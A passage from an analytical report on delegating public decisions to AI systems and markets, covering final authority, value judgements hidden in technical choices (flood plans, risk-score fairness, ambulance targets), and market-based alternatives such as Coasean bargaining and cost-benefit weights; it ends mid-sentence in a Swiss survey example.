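# Delegating public decisions to AI and markets: who keeps final authority over the public good

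## Public decisions, the public good and final authority

A public decision is a choice made in the name of a political community that binds its members, such as setting a tax rate, awarding a building contract or refusing a benefit claim. Delegating it means giving another person, body, machine or mechanism the task of deciding, under a mandate the community can withdraw. Legislatures have long delegated to civil servants, courts and central banks. Two newer candidates are artificial intelligence (AI) and markets. AI here means software that uses patterns in data to sort, predict, recommend or act. Markets include both ordinary markets and decision markets, where people bet on the result of each option and the prices serve as estimates that can guide or make the choice. Delegating to either reopens an old question in political theory, whether citizens and their representatives still decide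 the public good, which in this report means what their community ought to aim at together.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI-generated "minister" named Diella and promised to entrust it with all decisions on public tenders, as Dawn reported in *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025). El País, in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The newspaper printed the remark in February 2026 without saying when he made it, so he may have retreated from his promise or qualified it this way from the start. Either way, the word "final" matters, because a minister who signs whatever the software proposes has legally taken the final decision, though it is less clear whether she has decided anything herself.

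### Six steps in a public decision

When a river floods a town every few years, somebody has to set an aim, such as keeping people safe and doing so fairly. Somebody chooses a target measure, a number that stands in for the aim, such as expected damage per year in euros or the number of households flooded. Engineers forecast how each option (an embankment, storage upstream, moving the lowest street) would change that number. The council chooses an option. Officials apply the choice to individual cases, such as which homeowners get compensation and how much. After the next flood, somebody reviews the result and may reopen any earlier step.

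Real councils don't follow these steps so neatly, and often discover what they want only when they see the forecasts. Still, the steps show that "letting the machine decide" or "letting the market decide" can mean many different things.

| Step | AI systems | Prices | Decision markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | People keep this step, at least on paper | Nobody sets a common aim; buyers pursue their own | Voters or their representatives keep this step |
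| Choose a target measure | People choose it, or the system picks one up from past decisions in its data | Willingness to pay: the most money a person would give up to obtain something | People write it into the terms of the bet |
| Forecast the effects | A main use | Buyers and sellers each make their own forecasts | The main use: the price is the forecast |
| Choose | Only where officials must follow the output, or always do | Purchases add up to a result that nobody chose as a whole | Only where a rule binds the government to the price |
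| Apply to cases | A main use: claims, tenders, inspections | Whoever pays, receives | Little role |
| Review | Can flag odd results | Losses drive out sellers who misjudge buyers | Winning bets pay out by the measure, which itself goes unexamined |

Ordinary prices reach furthest up the table because they leave no common aim to set, which is easy to miss because prices are so familiar. Under futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, voters define national welfare and decision markets choose the policies. People keep control of the aim and the measure, while markets take over the forecast and the choice. An AI system that awards tenders may leave the aim unchanged and still decide who gets the money.

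### Three accounts of the public good

How much a community loses by delegating a step in a public decision depends on what the public good is. It may be a sum of how well each person fares, or of how far each gets what they want, in which case the best option is the one with the largest total. *The Common Good* (Hussain and Kohn, 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several versions of this idea, including the balance of pleasure over pain and formulas that give extra weight to the worst off. Economists tend to use willingness to pay, which has the convenience of a single unit. If the public good is a sum, delegation is mostly a question of measurement. Where a machine or a market calculates the total better than a parliament, the community loses none of the public good by delegating, though it may lose other things it cares about.

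A different view, with roots in Plato and Aristotle, is that some things are good for a community whether or not its members want them. Hussain and Kohn describe the common good (the philosophers' usual term for the public good) as the facilities and interests that citizens owe it to one another to care for, such as courts, clean air and free speech. They imagine a "private society" whose judges and legislators do their jobs well, but only for the salary and because others are watching. The results may be fine, but philosophers in this tradition still find a moral defect, because nobody cares about the shared institutions. Some also worry that private rewards will fail to motivate officials when public duty requires personal sacrifice. When President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, Richardson resigned instead,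 though doing so hurt his career.

A decision market is a private society by design, because it pays traders for being right whatever their motives. Its defenders can reply that traders only forecast, and that forecasting doesn't require caring about the public good. This seems a good defense of using the market to forecast, but a much weaker one of letting it make the decision.

The remaining account makes the public good the outcome of fair collective judgement. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguished the general will, which looks to the common interest, from the sum of private wishes, and wanted citizens to vote on what the general will is rather than on what suits them. He also thought that an outvoted citizen had been mistaken about the general will, which partly commits him to an independent standard. John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927),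 argued that experts cannot identify the public's interests on their own, because the people who live with a policy know what problems it causes, and that these people work out their shared interests through open discussion. Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), counted a rule as valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion.

Delegating the aim does the most damage on this last account. If judging together is part of what makes an aim the public good, a machine that perfectly predicted the outcome of the debate would still not replace the debate, just as a perfect forecast of an election does not elect anybody. A follower of Habermas could still leave the town's compensation sums to software.

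### Public goods and free riding

The public good is easily confused with public goods, the economists' term for things that one person can use without leaving less for others and that are hard to stop anyone from using. Flood defences are a standard example. This sense of the term goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1954.

Suppose the town has 100 households, an embankment costs 60,000 euros, and each household would pay up to 1,000 euros to stay dry. The embankment is worth 100,000 euros to them together, and if they split the cost equally, each pays 600 euros and comes out 400 ahead. But the embankment also protects households that don't pay. A household stays dry for free if enough neighbours pay, and its 600 euros achieves nothing if too few do. Paying makes a difference only if its own contribution decides whether the embankment gets built, which is unlikely. If most households reason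 this way and don't pay, which is called free riding, the embankment never gets built. The usual economic case for taxes is therefore that the state can compel a payment that leaves each payer better off.

This theory identifies what private sellers will supply too little of, but not what a community should aim at. Hussain and Kohn point out that the common good is a much broader category than public goods, since it includes support for universities and the arts, which may not serve every individual's interest. Conversely, a propaganda broadcast meets both of Samuelson's conditions, but few would call it part of the public good.

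### Principals, agents and who really decides

In economics, delegation means that a principal, who has a task and the right to assign it, gives it to an agent to carry out. The term "agent" predates AI agents and includes people. Voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes the two standing problems with expert agencies in the United States: an agency knows more than the legislature that created it, and its aims can drift from its public purpose through capture by outside interests or through internal pressures. To address these problems, American law limits agencies' mandates and requires them to consult the public and give the true reasons for their decisions. Judges can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they cannot tell whether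 its decision was right.

Why knowing more should matter so much is the subject of Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over what is decided real authority. In their model the principal can pick one of several projects that look identical until somebody studies them, and some are bad enough that nobody would choose blind. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, each at a cost that rises with the effort. If the principal knows, she takes her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her. Her expected payoff is then:

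*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − her cost of learning

In an invented example, a busy principal learns the facts one time in ten and her agent learns them nine times in ten. Her favourite option is worth *B* to her, and his is worth half that. She makes her own choice in 10% of cases, approves his recommendation in 81%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to act. Before costs, she gets 0.505 *B*. If she ignored him, she would get 0.1 *B*. So she keeps her full formal authority but is right to rubber-stamp his recommendations when she doesn't know the facts herself, even though his aims match hers only loosely.

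The principal also studies less as her agent becomes better informed and better aligned, because her own effort then adds less. She must divide her limited attention among all her subordinates. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm benefits from overloading its boss with more subordinates than she can comfortably oversee, because people who expect to get their way search harder for good projects. This argument applies less well to software, which does not reduce its effort when overruled, although the company selling it might. Citizens face a further problem because so many of them share the role of principal. In the same model, owners who share the gains from oversight tend to leave the work to each other, unless the cost of effort rises very steeply. Oversight of a delegate is therefore a public good, open to the same free riding as the embankment.

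None of this requires software, since a civil servant with a thick file has always had real authority over a hurried minister. Software may even improve some things. Caputo notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. But software reduces answerability, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as part of governing itself, so that better output cannot make up for its absence. Officials can lose their posts over a decision, but the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (El País, Uruguay). Officials can also refuse, as Richardson did, but whether software would refuse depends on whoever configures it.

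A market price combines the purchases or bets of many people, none of whom decided the outcome, so a parliamentary committee has no decision-maker to summon and no reasons to examine. But traders lose their own money when they are wrong, whereas officials seldom do.

### What final authority requires

Formal authority is too little to ask for, and real authority over every single choice is too much, since a parliament that re-examined each benefit claim would not have delegated anything. Final authority sits between them. As a working definition, a community has it over a delegated decision when citizens or their representatives can do all of the following at a cost the community can bear:

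- set the aim, and change it later;
- judge the result, on information that does not come only from the delegate;
- refuse or reverse the result while that still helps;
- end the delegation, with somebody else able to do the work.

Legal powers alone will not meet these conditions. Engin and colleagues observe that a regulator can demand a transparent system and still be unable to tell whether it has got one. They call legitimacy without the practical ability to act "institutional impotence", and ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

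The clause about cost matters because the cost of reversing a decision in effect determines how much freedom the delegate has. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent start without approval and can stop him afterwards, but only at a cost. Their political example is a president whom the legislature can remove by impeachment. Such a principal steps in only when letting the agent continue would cost her more than stopping him. If undoing a decision costs ten million euros, she will let stand any mistake that does less than ten million euros of harm.

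Suppose a minister signs 500 unread files in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each. She may have set the aim, and the law lets her refuse any file, but she has no basis for refusing one rather than another. Real authority lies with whoever prepared the files, whether that was a team of officials or a program. She could recover some control by reading a random sample. If 25 of the files are bad and she would recognise a bad one, reading 20 gives her roughly a 65% chance of catching at least one.

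With an independent central bank, parliament has neither formal nor real authority over any one interest rate decision, but it keeps substantial authority over monetary policy as a whole. Parliament writes into law that the bank must keep inflation near, say, 2%. The bank then sets interest rates, and no minister may overrule it, so that a government cannot cut rates to win an election. A separate statistical office typically publishes the inflation figures, so outsiders can judge the result, and parliament can amend the mandate or take the power back. Parliament has deliberately given up the power to reverse single decisions, in a field where the bank can correct much of a mistake at its next meeting.

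A definition of final authority has to say whether it applies to a single decision or to the policy, because a community can hold final authority over the policy and none over the decision. Final authority also comes in degrees. For example, the European Central Bank's mandate is set by a treaty that the member states can change only by unanimous agreement, so they have the power to reset the bank's aim, but that power is very hard to use.

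An AI system or a decision market with a legal mandate could in principle hold delegated authority as a central bank does. Outsiders would need to be able to measure its results, later decisions would have to be able to correct its errors, and people elsewhere would still need to know how to do the job. Public tenders meet these conditions poorly. Once a bridge is half built, reversing the award is costly, and outsiders cannot tell from published figures whether another bidder would have built it better.

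## Whether values can be separated from technical choices

The case for delegating most of a public decision while keeping control of its purpose usually rests on a short argument:

1. The public, or its representatives, set the aims.
2. Finding the means to a given aim is a factual matter.
3. So experts, machines or markets can find the means without taking over the aims.

Independent central banks depend on some version of the argument that values can be separated from technical choices, and Hanson's futarchy applies it by leaving values to voters and factual questions to markets. The argument appeals partly because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a machine knows what is good. If an engineer and a mayor disagree about how high a river will rise, the engineer is more likely to be right, and citizens lose no say over their aims when the council accepts her estimate.

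The weak point is the claim that finding the means is a factual matter. The river's height is a factual matter, but the argument holds only if everything else between the aim and the finished embankment is too, including the choice of a target measure, the judgement that the evidence is good enough to act on, and the way people behave once they are working towards a numerical target.

### Two flood plans

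Suppose a regional government has 100 million euros for flood defences and can afford only one of two plans. Each plan protects a different area, and each area has a 1% chance every year of a flood that destroys everything in it. The defences last 50 years, so each plan prevents half a flood on average, assuming people would rebuild after a flood.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| People shielded | 2,000 | 12,000 |
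| Property shielded | 900 million | 300 million |
| Average property saved over 50 years | 450 million | 150 million |
| Average person-floods avoided (one person going through one flood) | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Plan A saves 300 million euros more in property, and plan B avoids 5,000 more person-floods. Plan B is better only if sparing one person one flood is worth more than 60,000 euros (300 million divided by 5,000), on top of the property saved.

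No data can determine how much a person's ordeal should count against a building. The council would still have to decide that even if hydrologists refined the 1% and surveyors refined the property values. Economists can estimate what residents would pay to avoid a flood, but to use those estimates, somebody has to decide that people should count according to what they can afford. Plan A does better on expected damage in euros and plan B on the number of people flooded, so choosing the measure decides the plan. The property in plan A's area is worth 450,000 euros per resident, against 25,000 in plan B's, so the euro measure gives as much weight to protecting one resident of the richer area as to protecting 18 of the poorer one.

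Some of these choices look even more technical. Economists usually discount later benefits, counting them for less than earlier ones. At 3% a year, plan A's lead in property shrinks from 300 million to about 154 million euros. If the engineers discount floods suffered by people at the same rate, plan B still needs a value of 60,000 euros per person to win. If they instead change one cell in the spreadsheet so that a person's ordeal in 40 years counts as much as one today, plan B needs only about 31,000.

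Now suppose the engineers tell the council that plan A returns 4.50 euros for every euro spent and plan B only 1.50. Both figures are correct for property. Presenting them as a finding that plan A is better would be values laundering, which means passing off a contested value judgement as a neutral technical result. This can happen without bad faith, because the engineers may not have noticed that they made a judgement. Officials were doing it long before computers. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a version involving language models (AI systems that produce text, such as chatbots), called "implicit value transmission". When people treat a model's advice as neutral information, they may take on values that came from its training and its developer's decisions. The paper adds that nobody yet knows how often people hand over consequential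 decisions in this way.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that value judgements also enter factual work. If he is right, the engineers would still make them even if a defender of the separation argument treated choosing the measure as part of setting the aim and gave that choice to the council. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Our moral standards, not the statistics, make us want far more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

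The obvious objection is that scientists could report only probabilities and let politicians decide what to do about them. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, so the same problem returns. This answer seems too quick, because a person can be 70% confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about the correct level of confidence. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. She argues that, for practical reasons, they cannot avoid value judgements when passing on what they know.

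The objection gives some support to delegation that stops at a forecast. A decision market's price and a software risk score are both roughly the kind of report that scientists should provide under this objection, and a council can receive either and still make the choice itself. The support does not extend to delegating yes-or-no answers, such as whether to flag a benefit claim or rate a defendant as dangerous, because those require a cutoff.

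The cutoff for acting on a predicted danger depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and missing a real danger does *k* units. If the probability of danger is *q*, the average harm is 1 − *q* from acting and *q* × *k* from doing nothing, so acting is better whenever *q* is above 1/(1 + *k*). For scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The cutoff is about 28% at 2.6 and about 6% at 15. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending is below the first cutoff but above the second, and no further facts about him would show which cutoff is right.

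### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every way

A government that has chosen its cutoff may still want the score to treat different groups fairly. Suppose software flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 500 people will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. In each group, the software flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of those it flags will reoffend.

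In the first group it catches 300 reoffenders. For 80% of its flags to be right, it must flag 375 people, so it wrongly flags 75 of the 500 who would not have reoffended, or 15%. In the second group it catches 120 reoffenders and flags 150 people, so it wrongly flags 30 of the 800 who would not have reoffended, or 3.75%. People who would not have reoffended are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

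Chouldechova showed that this follows from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that will reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend whom it flags. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same FPR and TPR. The designers could flag 15% of the non-reoffenders in the second group as well, but then only half of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 80% in the first.

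In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions. Among people given a 30% risk, about 30% in each group should reoffend. People who will reoffend should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who won't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can approximately meet them only if one of those is close to true. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to software.

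These results came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

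The tool's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), answered in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures show fairly similar accuracy, with a higher-risk rating proving correct for 63% of the black defendants who received one and 59% of the white defendants. According to ProPublica's rejoinder, Northpointe called the gap in errors a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

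Both sides' calculations were broadly right. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the figures for how often a rating proved right, but it barely changed the error rates ProPublica had criticized. Because the two groups in the data reoffended at different rates (51% and 39%), Chouldechova's identity implies that equally reliable ratings must produce some imbalance in errors, though it doesn't determine how large that imbalance is.

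The two sides were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given rating is to reoffend, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants to know how likely the tool was to rate him high-risk anyway. Better statistics cannot settle whose question should govern bail, and Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Even the base rates depend partly on what is measured, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will seem to reoffend more.

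### The eight-minute ambulance

A measure that tracks an aim well may stop doing so once it becomes a target, because the people who produce the figures change what they do. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who studied Britain's attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. He concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control.

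*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how this worked in England. The government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, based on clinical evidence that this could save up to 1,800 lives a year. From 2002 it also published star ratings, so services that missed the target risked public shaming and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. In 2000–01, 3 of 32 services met the target, and by 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales set the same target without the public ranking, missed it, and then lowered it.

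Some of the English improvement was fake, because staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" response times of just over eight minutes to just under. Health inspectors estimated that the worst of this cheating added at most 6% to a service's performance, but some services had improved by up to 20%, so much of the gain was probably real. A larger doubt is that each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening and therefore counted, and the share of calls put in that category varied fivefold between services.

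Inspectors also recorded allegations that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more callers within eight minutes. This would have been an efficient way to meet the official target without falsifying anything, but it would also have meant deciding how much a rural patient counts relative to an urban one. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the people who framed the target would have accepted the move. If the allegations are right, managers who were only supposed to find the means made a decision about the aim, and the minister who had set the target may not have known there was such a decision to make.

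Goodhart's law is only a tendency, though, and crude targets sometimes work well. England also told hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department, while doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them. Deaths fell by 14%, which suggests that the extra admissions were not just a way to meet the target.

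Software and markets can also optimize for a numerical target, and the danger probably grows with the number of options they can search. A dispatcher might think of moving three ambulances, while a program could test every possible placement overnight and find the one that does best on the target at the expense of everything the target leaves out. The program would take harm to the rural patients into account only if somebody had built that in. Human managers could have had misgivings about such harm, but in some places the prospect of losing their jobs seems to have outweighed them. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) makes the related point that many troubling results come from systems that work exactly as designed, so a search for malfunctions will miss them.

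### Writing the weights into law

Defenders of delegation can accept that these choices involve value judgements and still argue that delegation makes the judgements easier to challenge. Human officials make them too. An official who prefers plan A values sparing a person a flood at less than 60,000 euros, but she need never say so and may not know it herself. A program cannot compare the plans without a number, so somebody has to write one down, and other people can then object to it. Rudner himself took a similar view, that scientists come closer to objectivity by being precise about their value judgements than by pretending to have none.

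If parliament sets the value of sparing one person a flood at 80,000 euros by law, Plan B is ahead by 100 million euros, engineers can compare fifty other plans on the same basis, and the opposition can attack the figure at the next election. Parliament could also enact that failing to detain a future reoffender is five times as bad as detaining a harmless person, which sets the cutoff for detention at a one-in-six risk of reoffending. It could choose between equally reliable ratings and equal error rates. Santoro wants governments to authorise such trade-offs openly before a system goes into use. Caputo's 2026 article *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that AI could help by revealing the assumptions behind agencies' conclusions.

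This seems to me the right answer to values laundering, and it repairs much of the separation argument.

 

Finding the means becomes much closer to a factual matter once the aims specify weights, how bad each kind of error would be, and a standard of fairness. But this makes the first premise, that the public set the aims, far more demanding, because the public or parliament then has to settle a long list of numbers.

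For a simple choice, the list can be short. The engineers could report that the answer changes at 60,000 euros per person and ask the council only whether its figure is higher or lower. With eight criteria, the council would need seven such exchange rates, and most members would have no settled view on any of them. Politicians also have a reason to avoid precision, since two parties that would never agree on a number can both vote for a law that promises "safe and fair" flood protection.

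When an aim is vague, the delegate has to decide what it means, as the ambulance services did when they decided what was life-threatening. Language models do this too, and they agree with one another only partly. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that, in medical dilemmas about rare diseases, all 11 models tested put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics and mostly took it to mean equal shares rather than help according to need. But the models differed on whether to put doing good for a patient or avoiding harm first when the two conflicted. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally preferred stricter fairness constraints than people did, and that the framing of the information affected their judgements.

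Models may also give a definite answer where people hesitate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), models choosing between patients rarely expressed indecision, even when they could have opted for a coin flip. Extra training on a few examples often brought their answers closer to human ones, although Han and colleagues found this difficult in their own task. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), which concerned aid for homeless people, models ranked the same applicants differently from one run to the next. A council that asks a model once for the best flood plan will therefore get a plan that gives some weight to a person's ordeal, but that weight may change if the council asks again.

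Agreement with people is an imperfect test, because survey answers are not a community's considered aims, and the people models might replace are also inconsistent. Caseworkers often face a conflict between the official order of priority and their own view of who would benefit most. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) found that caseworkers departed from official recommendations most often on Mondays and early in the budget year. The paper treats this discretion as a way to bring in professional judgement that a formula would miss. That is a fair defence, but an applicant's outcome may still depend partly on when her case comes up.

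Stating the weights in advance works least well when people discover their aims only while deciding. Suppose the council values sparing a person a flood at 50,000 euros, which selects plan A. It then learns that plan B's area contains most of the region's care homes, and raises the figure to 70,000. The council may have rigged the figure to get the plan it wanted or found out what it cares about, and the minutes of the meeting might not show which. A partial test is whether it will apply the new figure to later flood schemes, including those that protect people it has less sympathy for. Before the council votes on the new figure, software could list the earlier and pending decisions it would change.

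## Prices and private bargaining in place of collective choice

A council that has to put a value on protecting someone from a flood will struggle to agree on a figure. Markets work without an agreed figure because each buyer decides what a thing is worth to her and whether to buy it, and nobody has to defend the total. If this worked for everything a community needs, parliaments would have little left to decide.

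### Knowledge that no ministry can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on ordinary facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts are spread among millions of people, each of whom knows only a few. A central planner cannot get them from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters.

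If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a can maker who has never heard of the mine uses less tin. He doesn't need to know whether the price rose because a mine closed or because somebody found a new use for tin. Dealers who do know move supplies around, makers of substitutes raise their output, and within weeks thousands of strangers have adjusted to an event that few of them know about. Hayek claimed only that they move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that they adjust perfectly.

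His argument is about authority as well as efficiency. He wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot partly because only they know how much their ends matter to them. A can maker who responds to the price of tin obeys nobody, and no minister signs files she hasn't read. But the price reflects only what buyers can pay, so it doesn't account for people who need tin but have no money.

### Bargaining over harm

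Prices also fail when a sale harms somebody who isn't party to it, as when a factory's smoke blackens the neighbours' washing. Economists used to recommend making the factory pay for the damage. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that stopping the smoke harms the factory owner, so the question is which of the two harms to allow.

One of Coase's cases was an English lawsuit between a confectioner and a doctor, who had built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen and couldn't hear his patients' chests over the machinery. Suppose that running the machines is worth 12,000 pounds a year to the confectioner and quiet is worth 8,000 to the doctor. If the court gives the doctor a right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him, say, 10,000 to keep running them. If the court gives the confectioner a right to make noise, the doctor cannot offer enough to stop him. The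 machines run either way, and the ruling affects only who ends up richer. No official has to know either figure for this to happen.

Coase knew that such bargains are rare. The transaction costs of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal often exceed the gain. Even without these costs, it can matter who starts with the rights. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that if bargaining is free and people are rational, they will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the rights. The second is that they will reach the *same* efficient result in each case, which holds only under further conditions, including that lack of wealth doesn't stop people from expressing how much they value the rights.

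A tenant lives beside a smoky workshop. She can pay at most 2,000 euros a year to stop the smoke, but if she had a right to clean air, she would not give it up for less than 10,000. Being allowed to emit the smoke is worth 6,000 a year to the workshop. If the workshop holds the right, she cannot buy it out and the smoke continues. If she holds the right, the workshop will not pay what she would require and the air stays clean. Economists would call both results efficient, because neither leaves a trade that both sides would accept. Bargaining would leave either result in place, so whoever assigns the right decides whether the smoke continues.

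### Adding up willingness to pay

Public goods usually have no market price, because people can use them without paying. Economists estimate one from surveys or behaviour, such as how much less people pay for houses beside a motorway. Cost-benefit analysis then adds up what everyone would pay for a project and subtracts what it costs.

The usual justification for adding up gains and losses across people comes from Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who each proposed a version of it in 1939. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation. A stricter test that allowed nobody to lose would block almost every road and railway.

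Cost-benefit analysis uses the language of markets but not the market process Hayek admired. An analyst in a central office gathers statistics and computes a total, which is close to what Hayek thought could not work. Still, people cannot individually buy a motorway tunnel, and a rough estimate is often better than a minister's hunch or the demands of whoever lobbies hardest.

Suppose a government can afford to bury one of two stretches of motorway, and both would cost the same. The Hillside tunnel would serve 1,000 households that earn 200,000 euros a year and would each pay 40,000 for it, or 40 million in total. The Docks tunnel would serve 5,000 households that earn 20,000 euros a year and would each pay 6,000, or 30 million in total. Hillside wins on total willingness to pay, although the Docks households would give up 30% of a year's income and the Hillside households 20%.

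Distributional weights correct for this by counting a euro for more when a poorer person receives it. A common formula multiplies each household's willingness to pay by

(reference income / household income)^*η*

where *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. With Hillside's income as the reference, a Docks euro gets a weight of 10^*η*.

| *η* | Weight on a Docks euro | Hillside tunnel | Docks tunnel |
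|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 40 million | 30 million |
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 1 | 10 | 40 million | 300 million |
| 1.4 | 25 | 40 million | about 750 million |

Building the Docks tunnel is justified if one judges that a euro matters at least a third more to a household earning €20,000 than to one earning €200,000. Leaving out the weights is also a choice, since it sets *η* at zero and so counts a euro equally for every household.

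Economists can study how people value extra income, but whether a government should count benefits this way is a political question. In 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* allowed federal agencies to use weights and suggested an *η* of 1.4. The next administration revoked that version in 2025. Elections should be able to change the weights, but I doubt that many voters knew they were voting on them.

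Many economists would rather leave the weights out and help poorer people through taxes. Louis Kaplow's *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy* (2004) defends this position. Here the government could build the Hillside tunnel, tax each Hillside household 35,000 euros and give each Docks household 7,000. Each Hillside household would still be 5,000 ahead, and each Docks household would get 1,000 more than its own tunnel was worth to it. This is a good answer if the transfer happens and less than a quarter of what Hillside could pay is lost in making it. But the office that picks the tunnel can't levy the tax, and if parliament never votes for it, the Docks households lose their tunnel and get no compensation.

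### Citizens and consumers

Weights correct the sum of what people are willing to pay, but some philosophers think public decisions shouldn't rest on such a sum at all. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Mark Sagoff describes asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them wanted to hike there and many would have gone skiing, yet nearly all thought it would be wrong to build the resort. Sagoff finds these answers consistent because the students were reporting their own wants as consumers but judging, as citizens, what the country should do with its wilderness. Adding up willingness to pay treats that judgement as one more want, like a court deciding a case by how much each side would pay to win.

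Economists reply that they can count such convictions too, by asking people what they would pay to protect a place they will never visit. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues used a survey to estimate that American households would pay 2.8 billion dollars to prevent another spill like it. This method counts more of what people value, but it still gives a rich person's conviction more weight than a poor person's. A better reply is that people can easily favour protecting a place when they don't see what they would have to give up for it. Asked about one valley at a time, Sagoff's students might have protected every valley in California without noticing what the country was giving up. That seems to me a strong reason to show citizens a cost-benefit analysis before they vote, but it doesn't show that the analysis could replace the vote.

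Markets treat things as objects for use, exchangeable for anything else at the same price. Elizabeth Anderson objects in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that some goods call for a different attitude. Somebody who sells her vote, for example, has misunderstood what a vote is for. Anderson also criticises valuing safety by the extra wages people accept for dangerous work, because a woman who takes a risky job to feed her children isn't stating what her life is worth.

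Economists reply, correctly, that every safety budget implies such a price, as the choice between the two flood plans did. But parliament could set that price by law instead of deriving it from wages.

### An offer that cut support by half

Evidence can partly settle whether putting a price on something changes how people treat it. In 1993 Switzerland was considering a nuclear waste repository in Wolfenschiessen, a village in the canton of Nidwalden. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), report a survey of 305 residents there, 50.8% of whom said they would accept the repository. The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which varied by respondent from about 2,200 to 6,500 dollars. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed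 their mind.

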